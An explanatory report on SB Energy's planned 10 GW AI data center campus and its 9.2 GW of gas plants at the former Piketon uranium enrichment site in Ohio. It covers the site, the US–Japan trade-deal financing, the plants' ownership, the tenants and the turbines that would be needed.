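# Natural gas power for the PORTS Technology Campus in Piketon, Ohio

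## What is planned at Piketon, and how much power is it?

The PORTS Technology Campus is a complex of AI data centers that SB Energy, a US company controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans to build in Pike County, southern Ohio. Gas-fired power plants would be built alongside it. The US Department of Energy (DOE) announced the project in March 2026 at a former uranium enrichment plant a couple of miles south of the village of Piketon. At full size the data centers would draw about 10 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, and the gas plants could produce 9.2 GW. Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026) equates one gigawatt with roughly one traditional nuclear reactor. Eight months after the announcement, the gas plants were still only plans and permit applications, and SB Energy was just starting to grade land. In later filings, SB Energy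 calls the project the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus.

### The site and the March 2026 announcement

According to the Department of Energy's page on the site, the department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, chose the land in August 1952 for the last of the country's three gaseous diffusion plants. Gaseous diffusion repeatedly forces uranium, as a gas, through porous barriers to concentrate the lighter isotope, and it uses enormous amounts of electricity. The plant began enriching uranium for nuclear weapons in 1956 and switched to fuel for commercial reactors in the 1960s. Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) notes that it stopped enriching in 2001. Cleanup of the 3,777-acre site started in 1989 and decommissioning in 2011, and neither is finished. In March 2026, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the enrichment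 buildings were in various stages of demolition, with some already rubble.

The old enrichment plant left strong power lines at Piketon, and WYSU reported that the density of existing transmission helped draw SB Energy there. In the registration statement for its planned stock market listing, quoted in *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SB Energy says the lines have room "in part because of the retirement" of the plant. DOE had already put the site on a list of 16 federal properties where it might invite technology companies to build, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

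The project was announced with a groundbreaking ceremony on March 20, 2026. According to a Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) fact sheet from that day, SoftBank and SB Energy would build 10 GW of new generation to power 10 GW of data centers. At least 9.2 GW of that generation would come from natural gas, with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding under a US–Japan trade and investment agreement. SB Energy and AEP Ohio, a regulated utility, would build $4.2 billion of transmission. DOE would lease federal land to an SB Energy affiliate for the data center campus, and SB Energy would pay to speed up the cleanup.

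Press coverage often puts the cost at $37 billion, which Ohio University (2026) breaks down into $33 billion for the power plants and $4.2 billion for the grid. That total excludes the data centers, whose cost SB Energy had not disclosed as of March.

DOE was not consistent about the 9.2 GW. Its fact sheet gives the figure as "at least 9.2 GW" at the top but omits "at least" further down, as does the Department of Energy's press release *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). CBS News, citing DOE, gave the total for all new generation as "up to" 10 GW. The fact sheet also counts the gas plants as part of "10 GW of new compute power", which confuses the electricity the campus would produce with the electricity it would use.

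Taken at face value, the numbers leave 0.8 GW of generation for which DOE named no fuel or technology in the fact sheet or the press release. It could be more gas, since "at least" leaves room for that. Gas is also the only kind of generation that SB Energy mentioned in *Portsmouth Data Center*, its application to FAST-41, a federal program that sets and publishes a coordinated permitting timetable for large projects. Cape Fear Advisors, who write an investment newsletter, counted gas plants of 1.77 GW, 5 GW and about 3.5 GW in state and grid filings, for a total of about 10.3 GW. That is more than the whole 10 GW that DOE announced. The count should be treated with some caution, because the 5 GW plant was still at the pre-application stage in mid-November and the 3.5 GW plant appeared only in a filing with the grid operator. SB Energy's own registration statement still gives 9.2 GW.

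Coverage of the company includes two other figures of 0.8 GW, but neither is identified as the missing generation. *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reports that SB Energy told the Ohio public broadcaster WOUB that the first phase of the project would be 800 megawatts (MW). The reported statement does not link the 800 MW to generation. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*, a summary of the registration statement, lists 0.8 GW of data center capacity under construction at the company's other campuses. Piketon is part of the 8.0 GW listed as "contracted but not yet under construction".

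### Power, energy and two ways of burning gas

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant delivers electricity or a data center uses it. Energy is power multiplied by time. A 1 GW plant running at full output for one hour produces one gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a thousand of those make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Engineers size turbines and transmission lines for power, while fuel use and emissions depend on energy.

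No plant runs at full output all year. Its capacity factor is the energy it produces in a year divided by what it would produce if it did:

energy per year = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor

At a capacity factor of 100 percent, 9.2 GW of gas plants would generate at most 9.2 × 8,760 = 80,592 GWh a year, or about 80.6 TWh. They would generate 68.5 TWh at 85 percent and 48.4 TWh at 60 percent, which is close to the recent average for efficient US gas plants. AI data centers draw power day and night, so the Piketon plants would probably run well above that average if the campus fills up. Any estimate of their fuel use or emissions depends on the capacity factor assumed.

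Ohio's homes, businesses and factories together buy roughly 150 TWh of electricity a year. The ceiling of 80.6 TWh is a little over half of that, and the 60 percent case is about a third.

The 9.2 GW planned at Piketon is more than the capacity of any existing power plant in the United States. The largest, the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State, has about 6.8 GW, and the largest gas plant, the West County Energy Center in Florida, has less than 4 GW. Scioto County Daily News' *Massive 33 billion natural gas power plant proposed near Portsmouth* calls the project the biggest gas power site in the country, which is a safe claim if all of it goes ahead. Oil & Gas Watch says 9.2 GW is nearly enough to power New York City on a hot summer day. The difference from Grand Coulee would be larger in annual energy output. The dam depends on the flow of the Columbia River and produces around 21 TWh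 in a typical year, a capacity factor of about 35 percent. At 85 percent, the gas plants at Piketon could produce more than three times as much.

These comparisons treat several plants as one, because 9.2 GW is the total for the whole site. The first gas plant to come before Ohio's regulators has a capacity of about 1.7 to 1.77 GW, which is large for a gas plant but not unusual. Running at full output all year, it would produce about 15.5 TWh.

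Gas plants come in two main designs. In a simple-cycle plant, burning gas spins a turbine much like a jet engine, and the hot exhaust goes up the stack. A combined-cycle plant first sends the exhaust through a boiler to make steam for a second turbine. This yields more electricity from the same gas, but the extra equipment, which includes a cooling system, makes the plant cost more and take longer to build. Many developers in a hurry start with simple cycle for that reason.

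Engineers measure the difference by heat rate, the fuel energy a plant burns per unit of electricity. In the United States it is usually given in British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour, and lower is better. A plant that turned all of its fuel's energy into electricity would need 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour. A good new combined-cycle plant needs about 6,400, so it converts about 53 percent of the energy. A simple-cycle plant typically needs 9,000 to 10,000, and converts 34 to 38 percent. It therefore burns roughly 40 to 55 percent more gas for the same electricity, which is a very large amount of fuel over tens of terawatt-hours a year.

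### Seventeen buildings and their overhead

The most precise figures for demand come from SB Energy's registration statement, which the local reporter Salley (2026) summarizes in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*. The company lists 17 data center buildings with about 8,024 MW of critical IT capacity, which is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. One group of nine buildings has 4,248 MW, and another group of eight has 3,776 MW. Both work out to exactly 472 MW per building, so SB Energy seems to be planning one standard design for all 17.

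How does 8 GW become 10? Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from the law firm that handled the lease, has both numbers in one paragraph: a 10 GW data center, in which OpenAI is the customer for 8 "IT-GW". SB Energy's *Digital infrastructure* page also gives the campus a total capacity of 10 GW. The rest would go to cooling, to losses in transformers and power supplies, and to lighting and other building services. Dividing the total by the computing load gives

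10,000 MW ÷ 8,024 MW ≈ 1.25,

or about a quarter of a watt of overhead for every watt that reaches a chip. The industry calls this ratio power usage effectiveness, and 1.25 is a believable value for it. It is only what the two totals imply, though, and one of them is a round number.

SB Energy allows for more power relative to computing at a smaller project. Milbank (2026), from another of its law firms, describes a data center in Austin, Texas, with 70 MW of utility capacity for 50 MW of computing, a ratio of 1.4. At that ratio, the Piketon buildings would need 11.2 GW. A utility connection usually includes some margin for the hottest days, so the Austin figure probably overstates normal use, but it suggests that 10 GW is not too high an estimate of what 17 such buildings could need.

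The gas plants' 9.2 GW could carry all 17 buildings at full load only if overhead stayed below 15 percent and every turbine was working. Hot weather makes this harder. SB Energy plans mainly air-cooled systems, according to the passages that Cape Fear Advisors quotes, and these need the most electricity on hot afternoons, when gas turbines also produce less power because warm air is thinner.

The project would be phased in from 2028 through 2032, according to Cape Fear Advisors' account of the registration statement. In November SB Energy told Forster that it expected to start building the 800 MW first phase before the end of 2026, with capacity coming online in stages from 2028. It is unclear whether the 800 MW covers only computing or the whole load, but either way it does not match a whole number of 472 MW buildings.

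### A private supply or a grid connection

One way to power a data center is to build a plant connected only to it. The plant has to follow the data center's demand from second to second, and it needs spare turbines because no other supplier can replace the lost power when a unit fails or is shut down for maintenance. Because the plant sends no power to the grid, it needs no export permission from a grid operator, and it has little direct effect on other people's electricity supply, apart from competing for gas.

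The plant and the data center can also both connect to the grid. The plant then sells power into a regional market, and the data center draws from the same network, which also serves as its backup. In Ohio, PJM operates that network and market, which cover all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia. The details of the connection matter to other customers because a 10 GW customer whose own plants are late or out of service would draw on the supply they use.

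DOE announced something closer to the second arrangement. It wrote in its press release that the new generation would "connect to the local grid" and provide power to the data centers. CBS News reported that officials spoke of both on-site and grid-connected generation. SB Energy also committed to offer excess generation to the grid, and DOE wrote in its fact sheet that the project would cut its electricity use, or supply backup power, during emergencies.

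With the campus drawing its full 10 GW, 9.2 GW of gas plants would leave no excess power, and even 10 GW of generation would meet demand only when no turbine was out of service. There would be a surplus when the computers draw less than their maximum, or if the plants open before the buildings do. If the buildings open first, the campus would draw power from the grid instead. The order of construction therefore matters much more to the rest of Ohio than the near match between 9.2 GW and 10 GW.

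### From federal land to private land

In March the location seemed settled. The Department of Energy (DOE) was leasing part of the old enrichment site to SB Energy's affiliate. DOE's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026), written four days after the ceremony, stated that work would begin with an initial phase on 189 acres there, about 5 percent of the federal property.

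Two months later SB Energy applied for permits for different land, first from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which regulates the filling of streams and wetlands, on May 27, and then from the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) on May 28. In its FAST-41 notice SB Energy placed the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the DOE site. It listed data centers, substations, roads and "gas generation power plants" to be built there, and asked for no permitting help on the DOE side.

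SB Energy gave a smaller area in its state application. It told Ohio EPA that the 10 GW complex, including the gas plants, would occupy about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland north and east of the old plant, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026). The two filings also differ on who owns the land. SB Energy referred to "SB Energy-owned private lands" in the federal notice, but said in the state application that it held options to buy the land.

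SB Energy plans a single project totaling 10 GW across the federal and private land, a spokesperson told Forster. The company had not yet decided how much to build on each. Without that clarification, these papers and the March announcement could be read as describing two separate 10 GW projects.

Salley reports that SB Energy, in its registration statement, expects a substantial majority of the campus buildings to stand outside DOE's property. Salley also found September and October applications in Ohio EPA's records for six large data center buildings near Bobo Road, another computing project along Dutch Run Road, and the 1.77 GW gas plant.

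By mid-November, Forster reported, the area in the wetlands application had shrunk from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500. In late September the federal Permitting Council, which runs FAST-41, had attributed a delay in the Army Corps permit to a significant change in the project area "to avoid a cultural site". When Forster asked about the cultural site, SB Energy did not address it, but said it had several reasons for dropping the parcels, including keeping the development in one piece. "Not all projects are in this permit application," the company wrote, adding that it still planned 10 GW, made up of several standalone projects. If the application covers only some of the projects, that may also explain why the state and federal acreages never matched.

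Public descriptions have lagged behind the filings. On June 16, the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus latest gain FAST-41 coverage* (2026) still described the project as revitalizing the decommissioned DOE site, although SB Energy had asked for the council's help only with the private land. As late as November 19, Oil & Gas Watch placed the campus on land leased from DOE and gave yet another area for the complex, 1,501 acres. The term sheet that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November used looser wording that fits the evidence better. It described up to 17 buildings on several thousand acres "at and around" the campus, with the power plants adjacent.

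As of early December 2026, most of the 17 buildings are planned for private land, and so are the gas plants, according to both of SB Energy's May applications. Some data centers may still go on the federal site. The 189 acres from March are the only specific area there that DOE has tied to the project, and it is uncertain whether the 800 MW first phase will stand on them. Whether land is federal or private has practical consequences. Forster points out that SB Energy would pay no property tax on land that DOE owns, and the parcels that SB Energy brought to the Army Corps were the private ones.

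The name "American Energy Hub" has added to the confusion. It is a Department of Energy label for places, but in October 2026 J News Network's *Leaders talk jobs, investment as PORTS campus takes shape in Pike County* (2026) reported on a meeting about "the American Energy Hub and the PORTS Technology Campus", as if the hub were a separate project, perhaps the gas plants. The department's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State Launches Nation’s Next American Energy* (2026) describes American Energy Hubs as an initiative to redevelop former Manhattan Project and Cold War sites, and applies the name to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the new tenants are mostly nuclear companies. The department's page for Portsmouth likewise refers to $37 billion in investments "at the new American Energy Hub". Nearly nine-tenths of that money is for the gas plants, so it is easy to mistake the hub for the plants.

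## Who finances, owns and builds the gas plants?

Japan is to finance the gas plants, and a company controlled by the US government will probably own them. A SoftBank affiliate that is not part of SB Energy is developing them. Officials described the arrangement differently at first. Most of the money is still only pledged, as Japanese lenders have signed loans of about $1.9 billion for a project that the US government says will cost $33 billion.

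### A power plant from a trade deal

Plans for the gas plants became public on February 17, 2026, a month before the ceremony at Piketon. The US Commerce Department announced the "Portsmouth Powered Land Project", a $33 billion, 9.2 GW gas plant that SB Energy would operate, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. It was the largest of three projects in a first round worth $36 billion. The other two were a $2.1 billion crude oil export terminal off Texas and a roughly $600 million factory in Georgia for the synthetic diamond grit that chipmakers use.

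Two days after the announcement, local officials in Pike County and neighboring Scioto County reportedly still had no information on where the power plant would be built. A spokesperson for PJM, the grid operator, told Power Magazine that PJM had not known of the project before it was announced. The Commerce Department gave no plant design, financing structure or opening date.

The project came out of tariff negotiations. In July 2025 the United States agreed to charge a 15 percent tariff on most Japanese imports instead of the 25 percent that President Trump had threatened. In return, Japan pledged up to $550 billion for projects in American industries that the two governments consider strategic, including energy and AI. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, quoted by Power Magazine, put the pledge at about 12 percent of Japan's 2024 gross domestic product. They expected most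 of it to be subsidized loans, loan guarantees and other credit from public institutions, and little of it to be spent on buying shares directly.

### How the agreement is supposed to work

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in September 2025 that lays out the procedure. As Power Magazine describes it, a project goes through these steps:

1. A US investment committee, which the commerce secretary chairs, recommends a project.
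2. The president alone decides whether to ask Japan to fund it.
3. The US government sets up a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold that project, and controls it.
4. Japan has at least 45 business days to decide whether to provide the money.
5. If Japan agrees, the money comes mostly as loans. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) makes some of them, and Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI), a state-owned insurer, covers loans from commercial banks.
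6. The two governments share the project's cash flows equally until Japan has received a set sum, the "deemed allocation amount", which consists of the principal plus agreed interest. From then on the United States takes 90 percent and Japan 10 percent.

Japan can refuse, but after consultations the United States may then take a larger share of the profits and raise tariffs on Japanese goods above 15 percent.

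To illustrate how the split works, suppose Japan puts $100 million into a plant, the two sides set the amount to be recovered at $150 million, and the plant earns $20 million a year after fuel and running costs.

| | Japan | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each year, years 1–15 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Each year, years 16–30 | $2 million | $18 million |
| Total over 30 years | $180 million | $420 million |

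Japan gets its money and interest back, plus another $30 million. The United States gets more than twice as much as Japan, although in this example it has put in no cash. The equal split slows Japan's recovery, because the plant has to yield $300 million before Japan receives its $150 million. If the plant yielded only $10 million a year, Japan would need the full 30 years to recover, and the 90/10 phase would begin only after that. Japan therefore carries most of the risk that the plant earns little, and the United States gets most of the gain if it earns a lot.

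If Japan financed the whole $33.3 billion on these terms, the Piketon gas plants would have to yield $66.6 billion before Japan recovered its principal. Spread over 20 years, that is $3.33 billion a year. At a capacity factor of 85 percent, the plants would generate 68.5 TWh a year, so they would need to earn about $49 per megawatt-hour above fuel and running costs, before any interest. Over 30 years the figure would be about $32, although interest would have longer to accumulate.

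### The loans signed so far

JBIC signed its first loan for the project on April 17, 2026, according to its *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026). That was 43 weekdays after the Commerce Department's announcement. If Japan's minimum decision period began on the day of the announcement, Japan used almost all of it. JBIC lent about $630 million to Japan Invest 3 LLC, a US company that JBIC had helped set up with its own equity. Private banks lent the rest of the total of about $1.885 billion, and NEXI insures their share.

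*JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment*, a news report from May, put the planned loans for all three first-round projects at $2.2 billion, so the gas plants received about 86 percent of that. It listed MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank as the expected private lenders and reported that more loans would follow as the projects progressed.

JBIC's announcement does not name Ohio, but the gas plants were the only gas-fired generation in the first round, and a separate JBIC screening form describes a project of up to 9.2 GW in Pike County. The form lists a site of about 2,000 acres, made up of private land and parcels "within and proximate to" the old enrichment plant. Some of the turbines may therefore stand on the former federal site, although SB Energy's May applications placed the gas plants on private land.

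The $1.885 billion is less than 6 percent of the announced cost. JBIC calls it the "initial investment" and describes the project as including transmission lines as well as power plants. The announcement reports a signed loan agreement but does not show that Japan Invest 3 has drawn the money or passed any of it on to the project.

Other descriptions of the funding are harder to reconcile with this. SB Energy wrote in its application to the federal FAST-41 permitting program that the gas plants were "awarded funding by the Department of Commerce". That sounds like a US grant, but the department's role under the memorandum is to recommend projects for Japanese money. SB Energy then wrote in its September stock market filing that the plants had not yet been financed. The most likely explanation seems to be that the April loan pays for early work, such as engineering and equipment deposits,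 and the money for construction is still to come.

JBIC would find it difficult to lend the full amount. It made $9.4 billion of new commitments in the fiscal year to March 2025, according to IFR, a financial news service. If JBIC provided a third of the lending, as it did in April, its share for the gas plants alone would be about $11 billion. Japan had to change the law governing JBIC to let it lend for advanced industries in rich countries, and the bank then opened a special facility that will provide funds until March 2029. The campus is a six-year construction project, according to the Ohio public radio station WOSU (Shillcock 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*), so Japan would have to commit most of the money years before the campus is complete, or extend the facility.

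The Japanese state bears much of the risk, because JBIC is lending its own money and NEXI's insurance covers the commercial banks if the borrower defaults. That may help explain why private banks would lend to a project with no permits or construction contract.

### Who would own the plants?

Until September, every account pointed to SB Energy. The Commerce Department named it as operator, and then in March the Department of Energy announced that SB Energy planned to build the generation. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that a SoftBank subsidiary would build the gas plants. Rich Hossfield, SB Energy's co-chief executive, said in a department video that the company would start building the first power plants in 2026, according to New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*. In the FAST-41 application, SB Energy named itself as sponsor of a single project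 that included both the data centers and the gas plants.

Around the beginning of September, SB Energy filed the registration statement for its stock market listing (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In passages quoted by Latitude Media (2026), the company says it plans to keep and run the data centers but does "not expect to own or operate" the gas plants. An "affiliate of SoftBank that is not our subsidiary" is developing them. When SB Energy filed, nobody had financed, built or contracted for the plants, and the company described their permits as the responsibility of "the developer and owner".

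SB Energy's registration statement deserves more weight than the earlier announcements because a company that misleads investors in such a filing can be liable for their losses. In it, SB Energy states what it expects not to own, but not who the owner will be. In the passages that Latitude Media quotes, SB Energy identifies the developer only by its relation to SoftBank.

Latitude Media reports that the US government will own the plants. This is consistent with the memorandum, under which the government sets up and controls a special-purpose company for each project. It is also consistent with plans for other gas plants under the same trade deal. The energy company NextEra is to build $33 billion of gas plants in Texas and Pennsylvania, which Japan and the United States will own jointly, according to *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* (Marshall and Camacho,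 2026).

If Piketon follows that model, Japanese lenders fund Japan Invest 3, which invests in a project company that the US government controls, and that company has SoftBank's affiliate develop the plants and perhaps run them. This chain is reconstructed from several documents. JBIC does not disclose what Japan Invest 3 receives in return for its investment, and it is unclear whether the US project company exists yet.

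SB Energy's role may never have really changed, because officials may have used the name of SoftBank's best-known American energy company for the whole group. A list of potential investments that the two governments drew up after the memorandum gives this some support. According to Power Magazine, it listed SoftBank Group itself for up to $25 billion of work on large-scale power infrastructure, from design and procurement to operations and maintenance. Another possibility is that SoftBank preferred to keep a $33 billion project out of a company it was about to take public. Latitude Media regards the vagueness in the filing as deliberate.

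Figures from a later version of the filing, dated November 19, are consistent with the September statement. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary, gives SB Energy's expected capital spending on its contracted projects as $176 billion over roughly six years, including $173 billion for data centers. The remaining $3 billion would not cover $33 billion of gas plants. SB Energy reports that it is investing in the early development of large gas plants to supply its data centers, but Latitude Media found no link in the filing between that investment and Piketon.

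The separation means that SB Energy has committed to deliver data centers whose main power supply it does not own, although SoftBank controls both SB Energy and the developer. It is unclear why SB Energy applied for permits on land that was to include the gas plants if another company is responsible for the permits. SB Energy may have been acting for the affiliate, or the division of work may have changed over the summer. Ownership also matters to local government, because federal ownership could keep a $33 billion asset off the property tax rolls.

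### The Portsmouth Consortium

Many of the companies that hope to build or supply the plants belong to the Portsmouth Consortium. It was launched on March 21, 2026, the day after the ceremony, and SoftBank Group runs its secretariat. SoftBank Group's *Launch of the “Portsmouth Consortium”* (2026) lists 21 companies that "expressed their intention to participate" in the power and AI project:

- Seven banks: Mizuho, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui, Citi, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley
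- Two engineering and construction companies: Bechtel and Kiewit
- The turbine maker GE Vernova and the gas pipeline company Kinder Morgan
- Five makers of electrical equipment and cable: Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric, Fujikura and Sumitomo Electric
- Four suppliers of cooling, batteries and electronic components: Carrier, Panasonic, Murata and TDK
- SoftBank Group

Membership is an expression of interest and does not commit anyone to buy or supply anything. SoftBank Group says the purpose is to take part in the project and maximize "business opportunities". Of the 14 members that are not banks, all except Sumitomo Electric had already appeared on the governments' list of potential investments.

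Potential equipment orders help explain why Japan would accept such a lopsided split of the profits. Sales could return money to Japan sooner than its share of the profits would. Trade Minister Ryosei Akazawa told reporters in February that SoftBank, Toshiba and Hitachi were interested in taking part, according to Energy Connects' *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US’s Largest*. When JBIC announced its loan, it noted that some Japanese companies hoped to supply generation and transmission equipment. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) also named small firms, such as Tashiro and Kaneda, that would like to supply equipment and parts for the first-round projects.

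Bechtel and Kiewit are the obvious candidates to build the plants. Both build large power stations, and the governments' list gave each company up to $25 billion of work. Membership in the consortium does not give either company a construction contract, and SB Energy said in September that the plants were not yet contracted, which suggests that nobody held one then. SB Energy has its own construction business, Studio 151, but its experience is in data centers. Turbines could still have been ordered by then, since developers often reserve them long before they choose a builder.

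### OpenAI, Nvidia and the demand for power

The case for building 9.2 GW of gas plants in rural Ohio depends on the data centers, whose only announced tenant is OpenAI. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease under which SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, according to Kirkland & Ellis, and OpenAI will be the customer for all 8 GW of its critical IT capacity. This lease of data center capacity gives the gas plants a likely source of demand, but a lender to the plants would also want a contract that fixes who buys their electricity and at what price.

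Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, will be the exclusive provider of AI computing infrastructure at the campus. SiliconANGLE reports that it will also provide a "residual value guarantee" of up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW. In such an arrangement, the guarantor generally promises that an asset will be worth a set amount at a later date and pays the difference if it is worth less. This makes lenders more willing to finance specialized buildings that might be hard to lease again if the tenant left.

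The 4.25 GW matches the group of nine buildings in SB Energy's filing. Nvidia has an option to guarantee another 3.78 GW, which matches the other eight. If Nvidia declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor. Roughly half of the campus therefore has no guarantor so far. This matters for the gas plants because the nine buildings would draw only about 5.3 GW of the 9.2 GW, even with a quarter added for overhead.

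The guarantee's $105 billion limit exceeds the estimated cost of the first nine buildings, about $84 billion. That estimate uses the average for SB Energy's planned data center spending, which is $173 billion for 8.8 GW of contracted capacity at three campuses, or nearly $20 billion per gigawatt. It is rough because costs may differ between campuses. If the guarantee pays out as its limit suggests, lenders to the first half of the campus would be well protected. Nothing in these descriptions indicates that the guarantee also covers the gas plants.

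The same few companies have several roles in these deals. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026, so the tenant is also a shareholder. Nvidia is a supplier, guarantor and investor. At a smaller campus called Cosmos, SB Energy describes SoftBank as both an investor and a customer, according to Renaissance Capital. These shared interests can make the partners more patient if the project runs late. But they also leave the campus with little outside support if demand for AI computing disappoints, because the tenant, the chip supplier and the main shareholder would probably all suffer at once.

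### SB Energy's record and its delayed share sale

SB Energy began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to data centers in 2025, when it bought Studio 151. According to the registration statement, its only operating assets as of June 2026 were about 2.2 GW of solar farms and battery storage in California and Texas. It had no gas plant, and its first two data center projects were still under construction. In the FAST-41 application, however, SB Energy claimed a record of "building, and operating gigawatt-scale data center and power generation infrastructure".

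SB Energy had revenue of $138.7 million in the first half of 2026 and a backlog of $439 billion in expected revenue from signed contracts, according to Latitude Media. Data centers account for $430 billion of the backlog. Quartr reports a net loss of $1.9 billion for the first nine months of the year. Most of that came from non-cash accounting items, and the loss without them was $117 million. At the end of September, the company had about $1 billion of unrestricted cash and $4.6 billion of debt.

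SB Energy has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq under the symbol SBE to raise new money. When it announced the public filing, it had not set a price or the number of shares. Latitude Media cites reports that it aims to raise $5 billion to $7 billion. That is at most 4 percent of the planned capital spending, so SB Energy will have to borrow most of the rest, backed by OpenAI's rent and Nvidia's guarantee.

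In October, people familiar with the discussions said that SB Energy was considering listing in December or possibly the following year, later than expected, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. The November filing shows that the company was still pursuing a listing. Some of Nvidia's money is tied to the listing. Nvidia has agreed to buy $1.5 billion of shares at the listing price, and by November it had also agreed to a $1.5 billion prepaid forward, a contract in which the buyer pays first and receives the shares later.

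A late listing could delay the gas plants only indirectly, through the data centers, because the plants depend on Japanese money and are not part of SB Energy. If the data centers fall behind for lack of cash, Japan would have less reason to pay for plants to supply them, unless the plants could earn enough by selling power to the grid.

### The tariff ruling and Japan's incentive to pay

The agreement relies on the threat of tariffs to hold Japan to its pledge. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court weakened that threat by ruling that the country-by-country tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers were illegal. Trump responded with a 10 percent tariff on most imports. IFR reported that the ruling had called the basis of the original deal into question.

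Japan had promised up to $550 billion to get a threatened 25 percent tariff reduced to 15 percent. After the ruling, the president could no longer use the same powers to carry out the threat, and the new 10 percent rate was lower than the 15 percent Japan had negotiated. If the Japanese government disliked the profit split, it now had a better argument for delaying or lending less.

Japan still had reasons to cooperate. The ruling did not affect the tariffs on cars, Japan's largest export to the United States, because those tariffs rest on a separate national security law. A president can also impose tariffs under other laws. Japan depends on the United States for its defense, and Japanese manufacturers hope to win orders.

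Japan has continued to invest. In March, the two governments announced the NextEra gas projects and up to $40 billion of small nuclear reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, which GE Vernova and Hitachi are to supply. The first loans for the Ohio gas plants followed in April, two months after the ruling. In August, JBIC (2026) signed a loan for a gas project in Pennsylvania, part of a package of about $2.4 billion. The same day, it signed another for a gas project in Texas, part of a package of about $2.2 billion. In September, Japan's trade minister reported progress on the next round and expected AI and chips to make up a large part of it (Stan, 2026, *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*).

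The fear that Japan would withdraw has not come true, but continuing has cost it relatively little because the amounts are still small. The packages for Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas total about $6.5 billion, roughly a tenth of the $66 billion announced for gas plants in the three states. They cover about 14 percent of the announced cost of the Pennsylvania and Texas projects, but less than 6 percent for Ohio. A loan covering much of the remaining $31 billion for Piketon would be much better evidence of Japan's commitment than anything it has signed so far.

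## What turbines would 9.2 gigawatts need, and can they be had in time?

SoftBank began paying for turbines and other power equipment ten months before anyone announced a gas plant in Ohio, and by early 2026 it had reserved more capacity than the gas plants need. It has since given up some of that equipment and taken a loss of $3.7 billion. An SB Energy executive says the turbines for the first phase at Piketon have already been bought, but the evidence that turbines have been secured for the later phases is much weaker.

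### The first gas plant is probably simple cycle

The design took shape late. In a questionnaire published in May with the *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026) of JBIC, Japan's state lender, the developer wrote that the exact location of the gas turbines was not final and that it had no environmental permit package ready. By autumn, the plans for the first gas plant, of 1.7 to 1.77 GW, were firm enough for applications to Ohio regulators. Oil & Gas Watch does not name the turbines in its account of the applications.

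Capacity alone does not identify the machines, because several designs could add up to 1.77 GW. The emissions are more informative. Oil & Gas Watch reports that the initial phase could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. At full output all year, a 1.77 GW plant would generate about 15.5 TWh, so 9 million US tons works out to about 1,160 pounds per megawatt-hour. Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu. The implied heat rate is therefore

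1,160 ÷ 117 ≈ 9.9 million Btu per megawatt-hour, or 9,900 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

With 1.7 GW instead of 1.77 GW, the heat rate would be about 10,300 Btu per kilowatt-hour. A new combined-cycle plant uses about 6,400 and a simple-cycle plant 9,000 to 10,000, so the first gas plant appears to be simple cycle.

This is an inference, and the 9 million tons may include emissions from more than the turbines. Applicants usually report the most a plant could emit, with allowances for start-ups and backup equipment. But a combined-cycle plant of this size would emit about 5.8 million tons, and such allowances seem unlikely to raise that by more than half. Even if the plants start as simple-cycle, they could still become combined-cycle, because SoftBank's affiliate can add the steam stage later if it leaves room on the site.

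### 9.2 GW counted in machines

The largest gas turbines for the American grid, such as GE Vernova's 7HA.03, produce about 430 MW each. Two of them and a steam turbine make a combined-cycle block of about 1,300 MW. Smaller options include turbines derived from aircraft engines, which produce around 50 MW, and gas-burning piston engines, the larger of which produce about 19 MW. The table divides the planned capacity by these typical outputs.

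| Design | Output per unit | Units for 1.77 GW | Units for 9.2 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined-cycle block with two large gas turbines | 1,300 MW | 1.4 | 7 |
| Large gas turbine, simple cycle | 430 MW | 4 | 21 |
| Mid-size gas turbine, simple cycle | 240 MW | 7 | 38 |
| Aircraft-derived gas turbine, simple cycle | 50 MW | 35 | 184 |
| Large gas engine | 19 MW | 93 | 484 |

The real numbers would be higher, to allow for hot days and spare units.

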